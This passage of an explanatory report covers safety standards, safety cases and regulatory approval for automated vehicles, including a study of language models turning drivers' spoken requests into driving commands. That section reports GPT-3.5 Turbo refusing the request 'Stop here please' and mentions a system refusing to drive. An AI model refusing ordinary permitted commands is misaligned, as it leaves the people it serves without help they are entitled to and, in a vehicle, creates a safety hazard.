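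Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the system, restricting where or how fast it drives, or handing control to a person. They search for unknown ones through analysis, varied simulation and road driving, and deal with each one they find in the same way. They then estimate the residual risk from known and unknown scenarios and compare it with acceptance criteria they set themselves.

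Finding hazards through testing and fixing them works well if a few hazards cause most of the danger. Suppose that ten hazards each come up once in 100,000 miles, so that the car meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. A million miles of testing would almost certainly reveal all ten. Suppose instead that 10,000 different hazards each come up once in 100 million miles. The car still meets one every 10,000 miles on average, but a million miles of testing would reveal only about 100 of them. Fixing those would reduce the danger by about 1%.

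Koopman and Widen call the second pattern heavy-tailed, and criticise ISO 21448 for presuming that developers can still make the risk acceptable before release. Nobody knows how closely real traffic resembles either example. Waymo's low crash rate suggests that a developer can address enough hazards to do well on city streets, but the school-bus and roadworks recalls show that some dangerous hazards remain after release.

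ISO 21448 excludes component faults, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of the system. ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### Standards for AI, automated driving and the whole case

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, mainly machine learning, and complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), its life cycle begins with an assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI, followed by data management and model development. For example, if a network must detect children at 40 metres, the developer has to show that the training and test data include enough examples of children, in enough different conditions, to support that requirement.

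*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024) is the current edition, and ISO has already marked it for revision. It doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It covers how AI outside the vehicle interacts with the car, but not how that AI is developed. The models that drove the Corolla in DrivingBench ran outside it, so their training would be out of scope.

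ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), gives guidance on whole automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. It covers risk acceptance criteria, design, validation and the period after deployment, including how a company monitors its vehicles and manages changes to them. It replaced a 2020 technical report, and ISO has marked it for revision. It does not cover safety during development, so a developer would need other guidance on protecting the public from a prototype with an inattentive safety driver. It also exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published, which must include most of today's robotaxis.

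UL 4600 starts from the safety case. Its latest edition, the third, added driverless lorries in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard gives developers long lists of prompts that the case should address, such as unusual road users or maintenance errors, and recommends adding up the total risk. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show after deployment whether the case still holds. The shuttle's developer might count how often people step out less than 12 metres away. If this happened every day, an assumption in the safety case would be wrong even if nobody had been hurt.

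UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case decide what level of risk is acceptable, so they can write a well-organised case for a poor target. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's own requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient".

### Language models in vehicles

A car company that uses a general-purpose language model faces a further difficulty, because another company trained the model for other purposes, on data the car company can't inspect. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines what existing standards offer in this situation. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, built a partial safety case around a single hazard, delayed steering, and considered two possible causes: the model takes too long to respond, or it doesn't do what people want.

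They treated slow response as a matter for ISO 21448, because a slow model has not malfunctioned. The second cause comes under "value alignment" in ISO/PAS 8800, which requires the AI's behaviour to match human values and the system's intended purpose. The standard suggests measures such as adversarial testing and specifying values, but covers the subject in only a few short sections. With a language model, specifying values often means writing instructions in the prompt, and Feakins and colleagues found little evidence that this is reliable enough for a safety-critical system.

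To test the case, the researchers ran Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's spoken request and uses a language model to pick a command for the car. They spoke 30 requests to each of four models, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, and compared the results with those of a simple keyword-matching rule.

| Model | Average time from speech to command | Longest time | Distance covered in the longest time at 70 mph | Agreement with the keyword rule |
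|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 144 m | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 142 m | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 164 m | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105 s | 3.3 km | 63% |

The agreement figures don't measure accuracy, because the rule was often questionable. For instance, the rule and all four models responded to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane. Some results are more worrying. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In Claude's run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was blank, and the model ordered a change to the left lane.

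These are older models, and 30 requests can't show how often such errors happen. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as proof that the failures can occur. On response time, they conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars, which seems too strong as a general rule. Astra later completed the DrivingBench course with a typical delay of 4.9 seconds, although it drove very slowly. Under ISO 21448, a long delay is a performance insufficiency, and restricting the car's speed is a legitimate remedy. The restriction would have to allow for the longest delay, though, and in 105 seconds even a car at walking pace would cover about 150 metres.

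The refusal to stop is easier to fix, because the keyword rule recognised the request correctly and an engineer could send "stop" straight to the brakes, bypassing the model. Steering is much harder to handle this way because there is no short list of words to match. Astra's refusals to drive would be the same kind of hazard in traffic. Feakins and colleagues marked their own safety case as incomplete under both headings.

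### Conformity with a process and measured safety

A company can follow all of these standards without anyone having measured how safe its cars are. Conformity means that the developers did certain work, such as analysing hazards, testing the data and recording changes. Measuring safety requires an estimate of harm per mile, with a margin of error. Conformity is useful evidence, especially for hazards too rare to show up in testing, but it can't replace that estimate.

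In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing firm TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme over several months. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme met an industry guide and an international standard for assurance cases. This is good evidence that Waymo has a serious process and follows it. In the same month, however, the company was updating its whole fleet to stop its cars from driving past school buses. This doesn't contradict the audit, which assessed how Waymo builds and manages its safety case, not whether each version of the software drives safely.

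*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses as guidelines for approving releases. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a vehicle is ready. *In the Driver's Seat* reports interviews with nine practitioners, from nine companies, that support this. They described mileage targets, coverage figures and certification tests, but some also relied on engineering experience where the boundary was unclear. Two said that time and resources affected how much testing they did. One used structured safety cases but still found it difficult to settle the top-level question of what is safe enough. The interviewers concluded that meeting individual thresholds does not establish that the testing was sufficient.

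### Confirmation bias and independent assessment

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people write them to reach a conclusion they already want. An engineer who has to support the claim "the shuttle stops for pedestrians" will naturally look for runs where it stopped. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that some critics consider confirmation bias endemic to the method.

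*CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the document as paperwork. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can also manipulate quantitative measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

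Defenders reply that an independent assessor should look for reasons why the safety case is wrong. An assessor trying to show that the shuttle does not stop for pedestrians would test scenarios such as a small child in a dark coat or a person bending to pick up a bag. *Defeater Cards* also proposes that reviewers write down why they dismissed a doubt, so that others can check the reasoning later.

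According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The assessor reports how far the case conforms to the standard but not what it contains, and the developer does not have to publish the report. An assessor in this role could notice that a claim about children is missing, but might well accept a weak argument for one that is included.

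Independent assessment would answer the criticism much better if assessors could choose and run their own tests, as Liu's team did at Mcity, and see failed runs as well as successful ones. They would also need some power over whether the car is deployed. A developer who hires an assessor voluntarily can ignore an unwelcome report and put the car on the road, unless a regulator has made approval depend on the assessment.

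## What the law requires before and after a driverless car is approved

In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, a manufacturer needs a public authority's approval before it can sell a new type of car, so it can't ignore an unfavourable assessment. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. On 24 June 2026, governments using each of these systems adopted common rules for automated driving systems (ADS). Under these rules, a track test is only one part of the evidence a manufacturer has to produce.

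### UN Regulation No. 185 and the Global Technical Regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted the rules as UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, GTR No. 26. Both cover systems at Level 3 and above and have nearly identical technical requirements. But they belong to separate treaties with different legal effects, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

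| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Countries include | EU members, Japan, South Korea, UK | US, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | None until a country writes it into its own law |
| Who reviews the evidence | A type-approval authority, before sale | Depends on national law |
| Approval valid in other member countries | Yes | No |
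| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established in June 2026 |

The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text of No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation takes effect after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. The 1958 Agreement has 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to block the regulation. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Once in force, the regulation still won't bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply it yet.

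The GTR creates a weaker duty. A country in the 1998 Agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text, and to explain in writing if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

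### What a manufacturer has to show

Both instruments require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft GTR set no maximum crash rate or other numerical threshold for driving performance, though some of the detailed requirements sound absolute. Sidley quotes one from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

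For a robotaxi company seeking approval under No. 185, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company sets up a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through to service on the road. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
2. It defines the operational design domain (ODD), including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.
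3. It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It also has to show that each test environment is credible, for example that its simulator's limits are understood.
4. It writes a safety case that connects the test results and other evidence to its safety claims.
5. The approval authority reviews the safety case and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.
6. After approval, the company monitors the cars in service and reports safety problems to the authority. Each car also has to store safety-related data.

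The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained at WP.29's March 2026 session that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation 157, the earlier rule for automated lane-keeping, is much more specific. It sets figures such as the ten-second wait before a car with an unresponsive driver starts to stop.

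### The role of track tests

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes an approach in which no single validation method is sufficient. A track result is therefore used in the safety case as evidence for a particular claim, and is not enough for approval by itself. If a company claims that its car, travelling at 25 miles an hour, stops for a child who steps out 30 metres ahead, it can test this on a track with real sensors, tyres and brakes. The same runs can show whether the simulator predicted the braking distance correctly.

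The authority can also check the manufacturer's work on a track, through what the regulation calls confirmatory testing. The drafting group spent much of spring 2026 discussing how to explain this in guidance. The engineering body SAE proposed that these tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The assessor could also ask for evidence on scenarios that the manufacturer had left out. Another proposal would let the assessor choose cases inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and run them in simulation (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

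Confirmatory testing is a spot check of the track results in a safety case. Suppose 5% of those results are wrong and the authority repeats a randomly selected set of the tests. With 20 repeats, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong result, and with 59 it would have a 95% chance. If only 1% of the results were wrong, 20 repeats would give it an 18% chance. These figures assume that repeating a test always exposes the error, which it may not if the car fails only some of the time.

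Even if every repeated test matches the manufacturer's results, the authority has learned only that the manufacturer reported them accurately. The manufacturer may still have tested the wrong scenarios, or too few. To judge this, the authority has to examine how the manufacturer chose them.

The guidance proposals offer limited help here. An assessor could judge coverage by looking at the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and the traffic rules involved, though according to a footnote none of these is enough alone. For tests of how the car responds when it can't continue driving, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers explain their choice of scenarios and justify the number. Its revised wording dropped earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

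The statistical requirement would be the easiest part to specify. An authority could ask the manufacturer what failure rate it claims and check whether it has done enough test runs to support that claim, such as 299 runs without a failure for a claimed rate of 1%. Another proposal encourages this kind of calculation, but for the number of participants in user tests.

Another proposal would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of collisions during testing and, if the ADS had contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. This is much more useful than reporting a pass rate that hides the failure.

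WP.29's working party submitted completed guidance in November 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It explains the rules without adding obligations, so authorities will still have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough.

### After approval

Approval under the new rules depends on continuing evidence. Manufacturers must investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to update their hazard analysis. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* proposes that this monitoring should give an early warning when a system in service does not behave as expected of the one that passed assessment. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls operational experience the true test of these systems in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

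Learned controllers make it harder to meet the duty to find the cause of a collision. In October 2026, Japan asked the drafting group to consider whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own. Its paper cites limited insight into why the system made a decision, and difficulty reproducing its behaviour and finding root causes after an accident. If a network fails to brake for a cyclist, its developers can retrain it on similar scenes and watch it brake, but they may not know why it failed the first time or whether the same weakness remains elsewhere.

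The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would check how a company handles its data, trains and tests its models, and controls changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to approve every model update again (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Re-approving each update would be slow and could delay an urgent fix. But retraining can make a model fail tests it previously passed. The Dutch approach is therefore reasonable only if the audited procedures require the company to rerun its old tests and hold back any update that does worse.

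### US self-certification

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA issues, rather than obtaining type approval as they do in Europe. NHTSA can test cars already on sale, investigate defects and seek recalls. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that the federal standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, while the states control testing and deployment.

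Suppose a robotaxi has good brakes and airbags but can't recognise a stopped school bus. A European authority could refuse to approve it. In the US, the car might comply with every federal standard, since none covers how an automated driving system should respond to a school bus. NHTSA could treat the behaviour as a safety defect, as it did with Waymo's, but usually only after the cars were on the road. A state that required a permit might stop them earlier.

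The GTR does not fit easily into this system because, as Sidley points out, federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A stopping distance qualifies because anyone with the right equipment can measure it, but "free from unreasonable risk" does not, since two competent reviewers could disagree about the same safety case.

As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing methods and driverless deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA has also been seeking to renew its crash-reporting programme with changes (NHTSA, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

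Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. A single framework would spare companies much duplicated work, but it would also remove a check that some states now provide. Its effect on safety therefore depends on what the federal government replaces those state checks with.

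### California's permits

California's system has three stages. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy its cars for public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission also regulates any company that wants to carry paying passengers.

Closed-course testing matters most at the first stage. Under the rules that applied before April 2026, a company had to test its cars in controlled conditions that resembled the intended ODD as closely as practicable before it took them onto public roads with a safety driver. The company itself judged whether the results showed that this was safe. This is a reasonable use of a closed course because the results only have to justify starting a supervised trial.

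The later stages depend on road experience. Since April 2026, an ordinary car has had to drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can qualify for driverless testing, and another 50,000 without one before it can be deployed. The driverless miles are better evidence, but 50,000 is not many. Average human drivers would have about a 91% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash, and a car with ten times their crash rate would still have a 39% chance.

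The mileage requirement can therefore reveal that a car is very dangerous, but it can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. Safety also depends heavily on the rest of the application and on what the state does after approval. California can suspend a permit, as it did Cruise's after the 2023 crash in San Francisco.

### Approval in the European Union

The EU has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), authorities combine tests with the manufacturer's documentation, an assessment of its safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. Whole-vehicle approvals were initially limited to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type per year.

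Unlike the GTR, the 2022 text includes a numerical criterion. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the US average of 1.10 in 2025. By the zero-failure bound, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show from driving alone that its system meets the criterion. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new system will have far fewer hours, so the authority still has to rely on the safety case.

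In March 2026, the EU amended the rules to allow approval of automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. The European Commission first added technical requirements and validation through selected scenarios. A fixed set of tests is fairly persuasive here because a car that parks itself at very low speed, in places set aside for parking, meets far fewer situations than a robotaxi and can stop within a short distance in most of them.

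### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that these vehicles make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

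A car can meet one of the two aims without meeting the other. For example, a car that often stops abruptly in a fast lane might rarely hit anyone but cause drivers behind it to crash. A comparison limited to the car's own mistakes could miss those crashes, while one based on all road casualties would include them.

The Act was not yet fully in operation in 2026. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and implement the full system in the second half of 2027. Gardner wrote in July 2026 that the UK still needed secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. The UK is likely to use the UN rules for much of the technical approval, but a company will also need authorisation under the Act.

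### China's closed-course requirement

China's national rules, issued in 2021, require a company to test its vehicles thoroughly on a closed site before testing them on public roads. Before the company starts trial services with passengers or goods in an area, it must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated road testing there without breaking traffic law or being at fault in an accident.

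A car with 100 times the reported crash rate of American drivers would have an 89% chance of covering 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) without a crash. Meeting the requirement therefore shows that the car can operate on those streets at a basic level, which may be enough for a supervised trial, but it is almost no evidence of a low crash rate.

Approval for sale and ordinary use is a separate matter. In November 2023, four Chinese ministries began a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. The programme restricts approved vehicles to designated areas and combines closed-course tests with other evidence. The first two Level 3 approvals came in December 2025. One allowed a car to drive itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other allowed a car to do so at up to 80 kilometres an hour on certain roads in Beijing.

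China is also preparing a broader national regulation. In January 2026 its representative told WP.29's working party that the regulation would build on the draft GTR but add further and more detailed provisions. It may therefore show whether a country can keep the safety case requirement while giving manufacturers less freedom in how they support their case.

### Whether flexible rules leave too much to manufacturers

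The main criticism of the UN approach is that the manufacturer chooses the claims, most of the tests and much of the standard an authority will use to judge them. Even the concept of a "competent and careful" driver is open to interpretation. Under a guidance proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers are to explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no approach is presumed better than another.

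This could change the result for an identical car. In the earlier example of the pedestrian behind a van, whether the car passed depended on when the comparison with a careful driver began. A manufacturer has an interest in starting the comparison late, and an authority can object only if it notices the choice.

Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because once one country that applies No. 185 approves a car, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. A manufacturer could therefore apply to whichever authority seems least demanding, or least able to question a long safety case about a neural network. WP.29 has set up workshops where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. These should reduce the differences but can't quickly give an authority expertise it lacks.

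In a September 2026 paper, the UK reported that some requirements in No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An authority might therefore overlook a requirement, or two authorities might check it in different ways. The UK raised these mismatches so that the drafters could correct them, but the first approvals may come before they do.

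Politics may have contributed to the vagueness. The Council of the European Union notes that GTRs pass by consensus, so the text had to be acceptable to countries with very different systems. Richard Damm, who chairs WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, told reporters that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety". That may be true of its general requirements, but countries can agree more easily on a strict requirement if it doesn't set a numerical threshold.

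Defenders of flexible rules reply that manufacturers can train for a fixed test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A learned controller could become fitted to a test without anyone deliberately cheating. If a regulation listed 50 scenarios, developers would include them in training and tune the system until it passed them all. The controller might then respond to the particular look and timing of those scenarios, as the models in Fail2Drive responded to traffic cones and warning signs.

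Fixed tests also go out of date. According to Sidley, the GTR took roughly ten years to complete. A list of scenarios chosen at the start would have predated large driverless fleets and the first use of a general-purpose language model to control a car. AAMVA (2026), which represents US state vehicle and driver-licensing officials, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

These are good arguments against relying on a published list, but not against independent testing. An authority could keep its scenarios secret and change them for each application, varying the pedestrian's clothing, the starting position and the light. It could publish in advance only the number of runs and the maximum acceptable failure rate. Developers could still prepare for such a test, but the best preparation would be to make the car handle pedestrians well.

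No. 185 seems to allow this, since assessors can choose their own scenarios for confirmatory tests. Whether they will depends partly on money and staff. Running 299 trials of one situation on a track, at ten minutes each, would take just over six working days. Fifty situations would take more than a year, so an authority would have to run most of them in simulation. It would then need people who can judge whether the manufacturer's simulator is good enough, or a simulator of its own.
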